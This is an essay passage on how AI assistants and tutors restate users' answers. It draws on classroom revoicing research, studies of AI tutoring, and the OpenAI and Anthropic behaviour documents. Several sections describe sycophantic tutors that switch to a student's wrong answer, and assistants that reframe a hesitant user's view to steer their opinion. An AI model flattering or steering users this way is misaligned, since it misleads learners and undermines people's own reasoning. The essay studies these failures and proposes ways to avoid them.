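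A chatbot can also differ from a poll for good reasons. For example, it might move someone in the opposite direction by telling them about a new study that the poll's experts had not seen. The comparison is therefore better for finding cases to examine than for judging a model.

Chatbots and polls did differ in their effect on the spread of opinions. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of participants' opinions by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, but it rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot discussions. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged.

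Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the increase in spread. In a deliberative poll, a supporter of car bans has to listen to someone who needs a car, whereas an assistant may mostly develop the supporter's own reasons. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and the increase did not differ significantly from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07).

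## When the user is a learner

A student answering an AI tutor's question usually assumes that the tutor knows more about the subject and will judge the answer. If the tutor rewords the answer, the student may take the new version as correct, even if it isn't what they meant. This can help a student learn physics, but in a lesson about whether to ban cars, the student may think the tutor's interpretation is what they were supposed to say. Someone chatting with an assistant about car bans outside a lesson has no reason to think it knows their opinion better than they do.

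### Question, answer and evaluation

In much classroom talk, the teacher asks a question, a student answers, and the teacher evaluates the answer. In *Teacher-Student Dialogue during Classroom Teaching*, Howe, Hennessy and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks for the capital of Scotland, hears "Glasgow" and replies, "No, it's Edinburgh."

The sequence is a quick way to check facts, but it also teaches students to listen for whether their answer was right. If the teacher had only asked, "So it's Glasgow?", many students would have guessed that the answer was wrong. Students used to this may also hear approval or disapproval in an AI tutor's restatement, even if it contains no evaluation.

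According to *Reframing Recitation*, researchers have linked this sequence, also known as recitation, to lower engagement and achievement. Low engagement and achievement could instead be the cause, since teachers may rely on short factual questions when a class is already struggling. The Canadian teacher Ward Pycock says he used the sequence without noticing, with replies such as "What an excellent answer", and found that discussion sometimes faltered even on topics the students cared about. Praise like this can lead the rest of the class to think the teacher wanted that answer and has now heard it.

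### Revoicing

In *revoicing*, a teacher restates a student's contribution, often with changes, for the student to accept or reject. O'Connor and Michaels (1993), in *Aligning academic task and participation status through revoicing*, described how teachers use it in group discussions. Like many formulations in interviews and therapy, it often begins with "so", as in "So you think that...". The teacher may expand the student's idea, make it clearer to the class or connect it to one side of an argument. Students can then "claim or disclaim ownership" of the position, whereas when a teacher evaluates an answer, the teacher decides whether it is right.

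O'Connor and Michaels also note that revoicing can credit students with the teacher's "warranted inferences", conclusions that follow from what the students said. Although this adds interpretation, it can help a hesitant student see that a half-formed remark contained an idea worth discussing, and it gives the other students something clear to respond to. Their later chapter, *Shifting participant frameworks* (1996), opens with a student, Steven, disagreeing with Janette's idea about Paulina's recipe for a lemon concentrate and supporting his case with something Ted said. Teachers who revoice hope for discussions like this, in which students answer each other instead of waiting for the teacher to judge their answers.

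The right to reject the teacher's restatement matters only if students use it, and people seldom reject a summary even when nobody is grading them. The PPS school handout *Talk Moves Prompts & Responses* (2014) gives students wording for accepting or rejecting a restatement. After "So what you're saying is...", a student can reply "Yes, that is what I said" or "No, I didn't say that", and then explain the idea again.

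### Crediting an idea or replacing it

Two model exchanges from the education publisher Solution Tree show how much a revoicing can add. In one, a student says, "I plussed 4 and 7," and the teacher asks whether the student means "added", which changes the word but not the idea. In the other, a student says that 12 is the highest point on a graph, and the teacher replies, "So you found point (7, 12) to be the maximum?" The student gave only the point's height, and the teacher supplied its horizontal position, 7. This credits a student who had worked out both numbers for unspoken work, but a student who doesn't understand coordinates can also say yes, and the teacher won't find out.

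Howe and colleagues quote a similar reply from a real lesson. A student offered the rule "Only one person speaks at a time". The teacher said "Well done" and repeated the rule, adding that it applied "in a good conversation". She then said that, with seven groups in the room, "we should only be able to hear seven voices". Taken literally, the student's rule would allow one voice in the whole room. The teacher applied it to each group, as the student probably meant, and presented the limit of seven voices as following from the student's answer.

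The teacher gave the student no chance to accept or reject this version before instructing the class. That matters little for a rule about noise, because a teacher is entitled to set one. An AI tutor that replies "Exactly, so..." and moves to its next point also denies the student that chance, whatever the subject.

### Whether taking up students' ideas helps them learn

Howe and colleagues recorded two lessons in each of 72 classes of 10- and 11-year-olds in England. They counted how often teachers and students elaborated on or queried earlier contributions, and compared these counts with students' results months later, taking earlier attainment into account. In classes where students participated a lot, elaboration and querying were associated with better results in mathematics and in grammar, punctuation and spelling. More elaboration did not by itself predict higher scores on any of five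 tests, but it was associated with more positive attitudes to school and learning.

The link with test scores could partly be chance. The researchers tested 22 combinations of classroom features against each of the five tests, so they could expect five or six results to look significant by chance, about as many as they found. But chance is a less likely explanation because four of the significant results showed the same pattern, with elaboration or querying helping only when participation was high. The study also provides little evidence about restatement alone, because elaboration included students building on each other's ideas and teachers inviting them to do so.

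A trial in 76 schools trained teachers to get pupils to reason, discuss and explain instead of just giving answers. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Dialogic Teaching*, their pupils made two more months of progress in English and science than those in control schools, and one more month in maths. A follow-up found no effect on national test results the next year, though many schools had probably stopped using the approach by then. The training covered many aspects of classroom talk, so revoicing, or restating pupils' answers, may have contributed little or nothing to the gains.

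Other researchers have studied *uptake*, which means acknowledging, revoicing or otherwise using what a student has said. In *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,136 volunteer instructors on a free online programming course. Software scored the instructors' uptake from recordings of their lessons and gave them weekly feedback, and a randomly chosen half got emails reminding them to look at it. The reminders raised uptake by 7%, and the researchers estimated that checking the feedback raised it by 13%.

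The increase came from techniques such as follow-up questions, not from repeating what students said. Some evidence suggested that students completed more of their assignments and were more satisfied, but the course had no final test. The software also measured how closely a reply related to the student's remark, not whether it accurately restated the remark. If a student said "Maybe, but the buses here are slow", the reply "You support a ban once transit improves" could score well despite misrepresenting the answer.

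Similar feedback has worked in one-to-one teaching, which is closer to a conversation with an assistant. In a trial with 414 mentors of high-school students, *M-powering teachers* found that feedback increased uptake by 10%, reduced mentors' talking by 5%, and improved students' experience. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) found that feedback led peer tutors to use more talk moves, which are discussion techniques such as revoicing, and led learners to reason more. The feedback did not make the talk more evenly balanced, so learners may have had no more opportunity than before to correct their tutors.

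### How AI tutors respond to answers

Research on AI tutors more often assesses the quality of the teaching than what students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that 87.5% evaluated the tutor's teaching, while 38.6% measured an outcome such as learning or success on a task. A reply can look like good teaching without helping the student. In one study the review discusses, students were more engaged with an AI tutor than with a text but learned no more in the short term.

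AI tutors may explain more and ask fewer questions than human tutors. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 49 online maths dialogues between volunteer tutors and Chinese fifth-graders with dialogues about the same problems in which GPT-4o played both tutor and student. The human tutors asked more questions and gave more general feedback, such as "Good job", and their students often answered with facts. The AI tutor explained more, and its student tended to answer "yeah" or "okay". Because that student was simulated, these short answers don't show how a real child would respond.

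*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined an AI tutor that was instructed to guide cybersecurity students with questions. It classified the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations and found that 46.4% told the student what to do next and 26.9% gave partial support, known as scaffolding. The rest were probing questions, full solutions and generic replies. Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues had a category for replies that restated a student's answer or changed its meaning.

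Students seem more likely to keep working productively when an assistant checks their work than when it gives them the answer. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) analysed 16,851 ChatGPT replies to 203 programming students. Students continued productively 82.4% of the time after feedback that checked their work, compared with 62.7% after a direct answer. But students who ask for a check may already be closer to a solution, and continuing productively does not necessarily mean that they are learning.

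In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), seven computing students praised a human tutor for feedback that built on their answers or way of thinking, and seven praised an AI tutor for the same thing. They often called this feedback "personalized". If students value a reply because it seems to be about their own idea, they may be less inclined to check whether it still matches what they said.

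Students also sometimes acknowledge a tutor's reply without engaging with it. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes students who told an AI assistant "I understand" and then asked about something unrelated. Their "I understand", like a bare "yes" to a counsellor, may not mean that they agreed.

The strongest result on learning comes from a trial in UK classrooms of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, which drafted messages that human tutors could check before students saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) estimates a 93.6% probability that this helped students apply their knowledge to new problems better than human tutors alone did, and a probability above 99.9% that it did so better than pre-written hints. One tutor said that LearnLM prompted questions like "Okay, what made you think that was the answer?" Such questions get the student to explain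 the answer, so the tutor doesn't have to guess what it meant. But tutors often had to step in when the questions continued after a student had lost patience, and the trial did not test the questions separately from the rest of the tutoring.

### When the tutor repeats the student's mistake

A sycophantic tutor can mislead a learner by agreeing with a wrong answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested this with simulated students and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now well out of date. The smallest model's answers were up to 15% more accurate when the student mentioned the correct answer, and up to 15% less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. The full-size GPT-4.1 was less affected, switching to the student's suggestion on 6% of questions. The students who most need correcting therefore get the least reliable tutoring, because they suggest more wrong answers.

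*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to an AI's feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier responses. For example, a student might guess that heavier objects fall faster, hear the AI repeat the guess in more scientific language, and take this as expert confirmation. On a question of opinion, the student is even less likely to notice the problem, because no experiment or answer key will contradict the AI.

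### A physics answer and an ethics answer

Suppose a physics tutor asks why standing passengers lurch forward when a bus brakes, and a student answers, "You keep going when the bus slows down." The tutor replies, "Right, so your body keeps its speed until a force slows it, which we call inertia." The student already had the main idea, and the tutor added the precise statement and the physics term. Teachers are supposed to do this. *Talk moves/dialogic moves*, guidance from the Norwegian college HVL, tells them to revoice a child's meaning in "the most precise and correct terms possible".

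Now suppose the student answers, "The braking throws you forward," and the tutor gives the same reply. The tutor's physics is still correct, but the student may believe that a forward force pushes the passengers, which is a common mistake. By saying "Right, so", the tutor credits the student with the accepted explanation and hides any difference between it and the student's own. A better reply would ask whether the passengers speed up relative to the road. Someone who believes in a forward force should say yes, while someone who understands inertia should say no.

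In an ethics lesson, the tutor asks whether cities should ban cars from their centres. A student answers, "It's not fair on people who need to drive," and the tutor replies, "Right, so you're weighing personal convenience against the common good." As in the first physics reply, the tutor has replaced everyday words with textbook terms, but it has also changed "need" to "convenience" and implied that the ban serves the common good. These changes make the student's concern for other people sound selfish.

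Another tutor could have said, "So you're defending equal access against the wishes of the majority," which makes the ban sound oppressive. Philosophers would recognise both descriptions, but neither is the correct version of what the student said. A student who looks up "inertia" will find that the physics tutor was right. If a student looks up "the common good" and finds that it is also an established term, the ethics tutor's interpretation may seem equally well established.

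The teacher in one of Howe and colleagues' lessons avoided this problem. The class was discussing whether it was right to shoot the dogs on Ernest Shackleton's Antarctic expedition. A boy called Saleem said that he and a classmate both agreed and disagreed, because the men could have used the dogs as guards or for transport. The teacher thanked him and asked who would like to build on his point, leaving his mixed view as he had put it rather than summing it up as "So you think it was wrong". The arguments against it came from other students. One girl replied that guard dogs would not have been enough against polar bears, and another that shooting was kinder than starvation.

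Writers on ethics teaching also warn against presenting one interpretation as the lesson. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) says such teaching can go wrong when instructors frame issues one-sidedly or expect students to adopt their conclusions. It does not conclude that instructors should avoid political subjects. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) advises discussion leaders not to steer a group towards a single interpretation too early, and notes that inexperienced participants may follow someone with more experience.

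An AI tutor could easily become that more experienced participant. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people who discussed ethical problems with AI agents wanted to treat the agents as mentors and learn how they reasoned. The paper recommends that such agents show more of their reasoning and emphasize their conclusions less. A restatement like "you're weighing convenience against the common good" gives a student only the result, whereas the student could examine an argument about fairness step by step.

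### Whether students come to believe the tutor's version

No study appears to have measured whether a tutor's restatements change students' opinions. One of the closest is *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), in which people argued about political issues with an AI partner. When they argued for their own side and the AI presented the other, their opinions became less polarised than when they argued against their own side. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations immediately afterwards. The researchers attribute it to the AI's ability to show people other perspectives. That is an effect of hearing opposing arguments, which a tutor that rewords a student's answer may not present.

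Students' later work would be poor evidence that their opinions had changed, because they have a reason to repeat what the tutor said. A student who writes about "convenience against the common good" in an essay may only want a good mark. To learn what the student believes, a researcher would need to ask privately, with no grade at stake. Writing the essay could still change the student's opinion. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, people who accepted an altered answer moved further towards it if they also had to explain it, and essays require students to explain positions at length.

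### Factual errors inside value judgements

Many answers mix facts with values, so a tutor can't decide how to respond from the subject alone. The table gives some invented examples.

| Student's answer | What the tutor can correct | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "A ban is unfair, because everyone in the centre drives to work." | How many people drive | Whether a ban is fair to those who do |
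| "Ban all cars, because electric ones make as much exhaust as diesels." | Electric cars have no exhaust | Whether their other drawbacks justify a ban |
| "It was right to shoot the dogs, because there was no food left." | What food the expedition had | When people may kill animals to save themselves |
| "Utilitarians oppose bans, because everyone has a right to drive." | Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so this is an argument from rights | Whether people have such a right |

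In the first example, the tutor might find that only 30% of the people who work in the centre drive there. It should tell the student, because leaving the error uncorrected to avoid influencing an opinion would be bad teaching. But if it adds "so a ban would be fair after all", it draws a conclusion the figure doesn't support. The student may think a rule can be unfair to 30% of people, or may have been thinking of disabled drivers and exaggerated the number.

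The last example shows that ethics has some settled content too. A tutor can correct a student's misuse of "utilitarian" just as it would correct a misuse of "inertia", since the word has an accepted meaning. It can also tell a student who argues from consequences that the argument is utilitarian. Calling the student a utilitarian would go further, because people can make one such argument without accepting the whole theory.

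Some factual questions are also unsettled. For example, whether a car ban hurts local shops may differ from city to city. If a student says that shops will suffer, a tutor that replies "So you're repeating a common misconception" is as misleading as one that confirms the claim. The tutor can instead describe what happened in particular cities and let the student decide how far those cases apply.

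## Ways to leave the interpretation to the user

When a user says "Maybe, but the buses here are slow," an assistant could quote the user, ask a question, or offer a guess labeled as a guess. These replies leave more of the interpretation to the user than "So you support a ban once transit improves, which is a thoughtful, fairness-minded view," but they can sound mechanical or take up the user's time. Researchers have mostly tested how much people like such replies and how much they say in response, so there is little direct evidence on whether the replies protect people's opinions from the assistant's influence.

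### Quoting the user's own words

An assistant that replies "You said, 'Maybe, but the buses here are slow'" repeats the user's answer without adding an interpretation. Quoting the user is of little use while their message is still on the screen. It helps more in a long conversation, or in a new one a week later, when the user may have forgotten their exact words.

In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), 169 people talked with a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version of the chatbot quoted what people had written the week before, another paraphrased it, and a third referred to the earlier conversation only in general terms. In the paper's example, someone has written "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss". The quoting chatbot repeats this word for word, while the paraphrasing chatbot writes,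 "Last week you said that your teeth hurt". Leaving out "sometimes" and "when I floss" makes occasional pain sound constant. The researchers wrote the paraphrases themselves, so people drop hedges too, not only language models.

By the third week, people rated the quoting and paraphrasing chatbots as more engaged and more intelligent than the vague one, but they were no keener to keep using them. Ratings of the quoting and paraphrasing chatbots did not differ significantly. People whose chatbot quoted them worried more that it was collecting too much information. This was the only clear difference on six privacy questions, and worries were low in every group.

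Cox and colleagues then showed all three versions to 15 of the participants. Ten preferred the paraphrases, often because they sounded natural, and one person complained that the quotes felt like "copying and pasting". The other five preferred the quotes. Some people who liked quotes did not trust a chatbot to paraphrase them accurately, or wanted a reminder of exactly what they had agreed to do.

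Cox and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could put a quote beside its paraphrase when accuracy is especially important, as in legal settings. The car-ban reply would become "You said 'maybe' and that 'the buses here are slow', so I take it you're undecided." The user could then check the interpretation without scrolling back. They did not test this combination or whether anyone noticed the missing "sometimes".

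Quotes can mislead too. "You said 'the buses here are slow'" is accurate but leaves out the user's "maybe", and an assistant that quotes only the user's complaints could make them sound opposed to the ban. Voice assistants may also mishear words. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites an average word error rate of about 10.9% for real-time speech recognition. A misheard quote could be worse than a loose paraphrase, because people expect quotes to be exact.

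An assistant can quote users' exact words only if it has kept them. *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for supportive conversations that keeps recent messages word for word and condenses older ones into a summary when it runs short of space. If a user said they would "maybe" support a car ban and the summary recorded only that the user "supports a car ban", the chatbot could not recover the "maybe" later. Developers could avoid this by saving users' stated opinions as quotes.

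### Keeping the hedges

An assistant can paraphrase an answer and still keep its uncertainty, but this is harder than it looks. "You might support a ban, and the buses near you are slow" keeps the user's "maybe" but replaces their "but" with "and", so the slow buses no longer sound like a reason to hesitate. Keeping the "but" would be more faithful, but the paraphrase would then be so close to the original that the assistant could have just quoted it.

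Hedges can be misleading as well. Some people say "maybe" to be polite when they are firmly against something. An assistant that takes the word literally will misrepresent them as undecided, and it can find this out only by asking.

Simply telling a model to keep people's hedges may not work. Röttger and colleagues tried an instruction to preserve writers' stance, and it did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues gave the voice interviewer they tested a much simpler instruction, to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked a question included at least two. The interviewer ran on a 2025 model, and newer models may follow instructions better.

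Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software could check each question against the rules before the bot asks it. A similar check could compare a restatement with the user's message and reject it if it leaves out the user's "maybe". Checking would take time, and long pauses had already left some students unsure whether the bot was still there.

Developers can also prevent the model from rewording text. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for research interviews that lets researchers fix the wording of the main questions, in which case the software skips the step where a model would rephrase them. An assistant's developers could likewise have ordinary software copy the user's words into a reply, so that the model would choose which words to quote but could not alter them.

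### Restating only for a reason

An assistant could often leave out the restatement. It could answer the car-ban user with "Some cities improve their buses first, and others start by closing a few streets to cars." This reply shows that the assistant has taken in the remark about buses, but it doesn't describe the user's opinion.

People may feel ignored when an assistant leaves the interpretation to them. One participant who used the vague chatbot in the flossing study felt that their answers didn't matter to it, and others wrote simpler sentences because they doubted that it would understand them. Filler phrases are a poor substitute for paraphrases, which students took as a sign of listening in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues. Only 7.0% of the bot's 428 turns in those interviews were paraphrases, while 27.1% were just acknowledgements.

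Restating is most useful when the assistant is about to act on its interpretation. If the user asks for help with a letter to the council, the assistant could write, "I'll say that you haven't decided about a ban and that the buses are slow. Is that right?" Without this check, a mistake could go out under the user's name. In a casual chat about transport, the same check would be tedious.

### Asking before interpreting

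Survey interviewers have a similar problem, because an answer they suggest may not be what the respondent thinks. Their usual solution is *neutral probing*, asking for more without hinting at an answer. For example, if a respondent says "Liberal" when the choices are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal", the interviewer can read out the two choices again instead of guessing "Somewhat", which would add an interpretation. According to Tirumala and colleagues, AI interviewers can follow an instruction to ask again in such cases.

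An assistant could ask the user discussing the car ban, "Could you say more about that?" It should avoid "Would you support a ban if the buses were faster?", which suggests an answer and implies that slow buses are the only obstacle. "What else would affect your view?" is better, although "else" still implies that the buses affect it.

Gårdhus and colleagues designed the follow-up questions in their platform to help people develop their own answers. The platform can also reword one of the researchers' main questions to build on what someone has already said. One example begins "You said that you mainly use AI to help with writing tasks" and asks which tasks. This reminds the person of what they said and asks for a detail that only they can supply.

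In a pilot study, 40 university students took part in typed interviews with either this system or a trained human interviewer about how they seek help with their studies. The AI asked more questions and collected more text overall. Individual answers to the human interviewers were 38% longer, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers rated the answers' relevance at 4.9 out of 5 in both groups, and their specificity at 3.8 for human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI, a difference that was not significant. The results suggest that an AI can get useful answers with questions of this kind. But Gårdhus and colleagues did not report whether the AI's follow-ups were leading, and a study this small could easily miss moderate differences.

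Assistants may need instructions to ask such questions. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, only 4.9% of the turns included a request for an example or more detail. Tirumala and colleagues call the research on whether models ask useful follow-up questions inconclusive.

Questions can help people reason as well as express themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether the reasons given for divisive claims supported them. People recognised flawed arguments better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it explained the flaw directly. However, the AI in that experiment was always right, and its questions pointed to the answer. Well-chosen questions about a car ban could lead someone to the assistant's opinion while letting them feel they had reached it alone.

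Answering questions also takes effort, and students in the LearnLM trial sometimes lost patience with them. A user who wants a quick fact about car bans may not want to answer a series of questions.

### A chatbot with separate rules for echoing and reframing

The chatbot in *Hear You in Silence* has separate instructions for repeating what someone said and for interpreting it. It runs on GPT-4o and first chooses one of eight actions, then follows that action's instructions to write a reply. The table describes three of the actions, with invented replies to the car-ban user.

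| Action | When the chatbot uses it | Its instructions | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | The user is vague, for example "maybe" or "sort of" | Repeat a key phrase as a question, without new interpretations | "The buses are slow?" |
| Recognize | The user describes a situation or a feeling | Reflect it back, for example with "It sounds like..." | "It sounds like the buses are holding you back, is that right?" |
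| Reposition | The user seems stuck in a negative view | Acknowledge it, then offer a new frame | "I also wonder if fewer cars would make the buses faster." |

The "reposition" reply is an argument for the ban, although it sounds like a gentle thought about the user's remark. It would suit someone who wants help seeing the problem differently, but it pushes someone who has only said "maybe" towards one side.

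Jiang and colleagues based the actions on ten videos of counselling sessions. The counsellors used "reconfirm" in 27% of the 289 moments the researchers coded, and "reposition" in 4%. In the later user test, the chatbot used "reconfirm" about as often (24%) but "reposition" much more often (14%). The participants were discussing burnout and a distant partner, so they may have sounded stuck more often than the people in the videos. Two researchers checked the chatbot's choices and agreed with 90% of its uses of "reposition".

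The test compared this chatbot with one that had a general instruction to be supportive and no deliberate pauses. The 50 participants found the chatbot with the eight actions more humanlike and its conversations smoother. When they discussed careers, they also rated its listening higher (5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.05).

Jiang and colleagues attribute these results to the pauses, because software found that the two chatbots' replies were similar in content on average. This average could easily miss whether particular replies added an interpretation. The study also did not compare "reconfirm" with "reposition" or measure changes in users' opinions, so it shows that a developer can write separate rules for the two, but not how each affects what users think.

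Pausing before an interpretation could make a guess about the user's opinion seem more carefully considered than it is. When the chatbot took longer than usual to answer a question about checking a partner's phone, one participant said its advice was more convincing than a quick reply would have been.

### Saying whose idea it is

An assistant can separate what the user said from its own interpretation, as in, "You said the buses are slow. I think you might support a ban if they were faster." The user can then accept the first sentence and reject the second. The original reply, "So you support a ban once transit improves", combines the two, so the user has to separate them before objecting.

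"I think" can introduce a guess about the user or a claim about the world. "I think you'd support a ban" is a guess about the user's opinion, which the user knows better than the assistant does. "I think a ban would speed up the buses" is a claim about traffic, which the assistant can support with evidence and the user can look up. If the user hasn't made that claim, an assistant that says "You're right that a ban would speed up the buses" presents its own claim as the user's. The bot in the study by Zhang and colleagues did this when it told a student "you're right" about a loss of jobs the student had not mentioned.

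No experiment seems to have tested whether marking a guess in this way reduces its influence. The best indirect evidence is that warnings reduced the influence of chatbots that argued openly but not of one-sided writing suggestions, perhaps because people could tell which ideas were the chatbot's when it argued openly. The disadvantage is that some users who trust an assistant may defer to an opinion it states plainly, taking "I think you'd support a ban" as expert advice about themselves.

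### Offering several readings

An assistant could also offer more than one interpretation by asking, "Do you mean that you'd support a ban with faster buses, that the buses are one of several problems, or something else?" A tired user may agree with a single interpretation because it is close enough, but if there are two, they have to think about which is closer to what they meant.

The choice of interpretations to offer can still be biased. For example, "Are you strongly in favour, mildly in favour, or in favour once the buses improve?" gives the user no way to oppose the ban. Even a fair list can suggest views to someone who hadn't considered any of them, and answering "something else" takes more work than picking a listed view.

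Long lists work badly in speech because people have to remember them. Tirumala and colleagues note a concern that people in voice surveys favour the first or last choice they hear, especially when there are many. Putting the possible interpretations in one question is also better than splitting them across several. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, students frequently answered only the first question when the bot asked several at once.

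### Making it easy to say no

Asking "Is that right?" after a restatement is better than moving straight to the next topic, but it makes "yes" the easy answer. The car-ban assistant could instead say, "I've got you down as undecided. What should I change?" This treats a correction as normal, so the user doesn't have to contradict anyone. An app could also show the summary in an editable text box, or put a "Not quite" button next to "Yes".

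Telling people to check their answers may also help. In the study in which voters were told they were open-minded, people corrected more of the altered answers online, where the instructions asked them to check, than on paper. But the online and paper versions also differed in other ways.

Inviting corrections can't make up for a careless summary. Suppose an assistant adds an interpretation to 40 of every 100 answers it restates, and users correct 30% of these additions, leaving 28 uncorrected. A better invitation that doubled the share users correct would still leave 16. If the assistant added an interpretation to only 10 answers, and users still corrected 30%, 7 would remain. In this example, avoiding most additions works better than asking users to catch them and takes less of their time. Frequent checks may also teach people to click "Yes" without reading.

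### Encouraging people without approving of their view

If a user mentions the buses, an assistant can reply, "Thanks, it helps to know about the buses," without adding a compliment. Zhang and colleagues recommend encouraging people's effort and detail while leaving their position open. An assistant following this advice could say "That's a clear example" but not "That's a fair view."

Encouragement is meant to draw out fuller answers, which matters especially when the interviewer is a machine. One student told Zhang and colleagues about not feeling the need to "delve deeper" when answering the bot. An interviewer that never sounds interested might get even shorter answers, which would leave more to guesswork.

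Removing praise is not enough. As the experiment on driverless cars suggested, users may be less suspicious of an interpretation such as "you support a ban" when it comes without a compliment. Some people also take a neutral reply as approval, so the assistant may need to say outright that it isn't taking a side.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. One of its general principles is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

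thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version. They include taking an objective point of view, not being sycophantic, and stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule about assumptions is the most relevant to restatement, because "you support a ban" is an assumption about the user. But it was only a "guideline", the lowest level of authority in the document, while the rule against sycophancy had a higher one. Under the October 2025 version, personalisation must not override anything above a guideline. A personalised assistant could therefore ask fewer clarifying questions, but it should not flatter people more.

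OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Among other changes, the update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user can supply such a premise, for example by asking why car bans always ruin shops, but an assistant also creates one when it restates "maybe" as "you support a ban". Checking only what users say would not catch the assistant's premise.

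Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It was written for the company's general-access models and does not fully fit some of its specialised ones. According to Lawfare, the constitution says Claude should present balanced perspectives rather than advocate. Anthropic acknowledges that its framework is not fully neutral between ethical and philosophical positions.

In a discussion of flattery in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell said that telling someone "something that's hard to hear" can be a way of caring about them, as long as it isn't harsh. Askell added that people dislike being manipulated but like others to look out for them without being paternalistic.

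An assistant can be balanced about an issue and still be wrong about the user. It could give equally good arguments for and against car bans, then end with "As a supporter, you may find the first set more convincing." Rules about neutrality and flattery might not prevent this. A more specific rule would be to attribute to users only what they have said and mark everything else as a guess.

Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules. *Claude's new constitution* explains that rules make models' behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, a tester could easily check whether an assistant follows the rule "Always keep the user's hedges", but it would be a bad rule for a user who has asked for a more forceful version of their speech. A principle such as respecting people's own reasoning covers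 both that request and ordinary restatements, although testers may disagree about whether a particular restatement violates it.

Written principles are also not evidence of what an assistant does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, but also as partly a target, which OpenAI's models do not yet follow perfectly.

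### When an interpretation is better than none

People often use an assistant because they want its interpretation. A writer may want help finding the main point in a muddled paragraph, and someone preparing for a debate wants a stronger argument than the one in their notes. A person who says "I can't quite explain it" gains little from an assistant that only repeats those words. In the counselling videos that Jiang and colleagues studied, 41% of attempts to clarify led directly to another attempt. Clients may accept repeated clarification in an hour-long session, but a user with a quick question may give up.

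Sometimes an assistant that only restates a user's answer would leave out something important. Suppose a user mentions that their partner reads their messages, controls their money and gets angry when they see friends. The user may not have thought of this as controlling behaviour, and repeating the details wouldn't tell them that it might be. The assistant could say, "I've only heard your side, but what you describe can be a sign of controlling behaviour," and explain why. This adds an interpretation, but the user can see that it comes from the assistant and what it is based on.

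A wrong interpretation can also help someone explain what they mean. The patient whose therapist suggested he was "cutting himself off" rejected the phrase and gave a more precise description. Similarly, if the assistant said, "I'm guessing you'd support a ban with better buses," the car-ban user might reply, "No, I'd still need my car for work." This only works if the user notices the guess and has enough of an opinion to disagree with it.

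Interpretation is riskier after a short answer than after a long conversation. At first, the user has little to compare the assistant's interpretation with and may adopt it because nothing better comes to mind. After the user has said more, the assistant could offer, "You've mentioned driving your mother to hospital twice and air pollution once, so access may matter more to you. Does it?" The user can check whether they said those things and still disagree with the conclusion, since how often people mention something doesn't always show how much they care about it.

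An assistant can act on an interpretation without stating it. If it treats the car-ban user as a supporter, it may choose examples of successful bans, or offer to find a local campaign, without writing "you support a ban". The user then has no sentence to object to. When an assistant's guess about the user affects the rest of its reply, it is better to state the guess: "I'm assuming you're open to a ban, so I've started with cities where one worked. I can look for cities where it didn't."

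People may also want an assistant to put a view more strongly than they hold it. If the undecided user asks for a school debate speech in favour of a car ban, the assistant should leave out the "maybe" and argue the case well. Giving the speech may still persuade the user a little, as arguing for a position often does. But in later conversations, the assistant should not treat the speech as the user's opinion. If the subject comes up again, it could say, "You argued for a ban in the debate, but before that you told me 'maybe'. What do you think now?"
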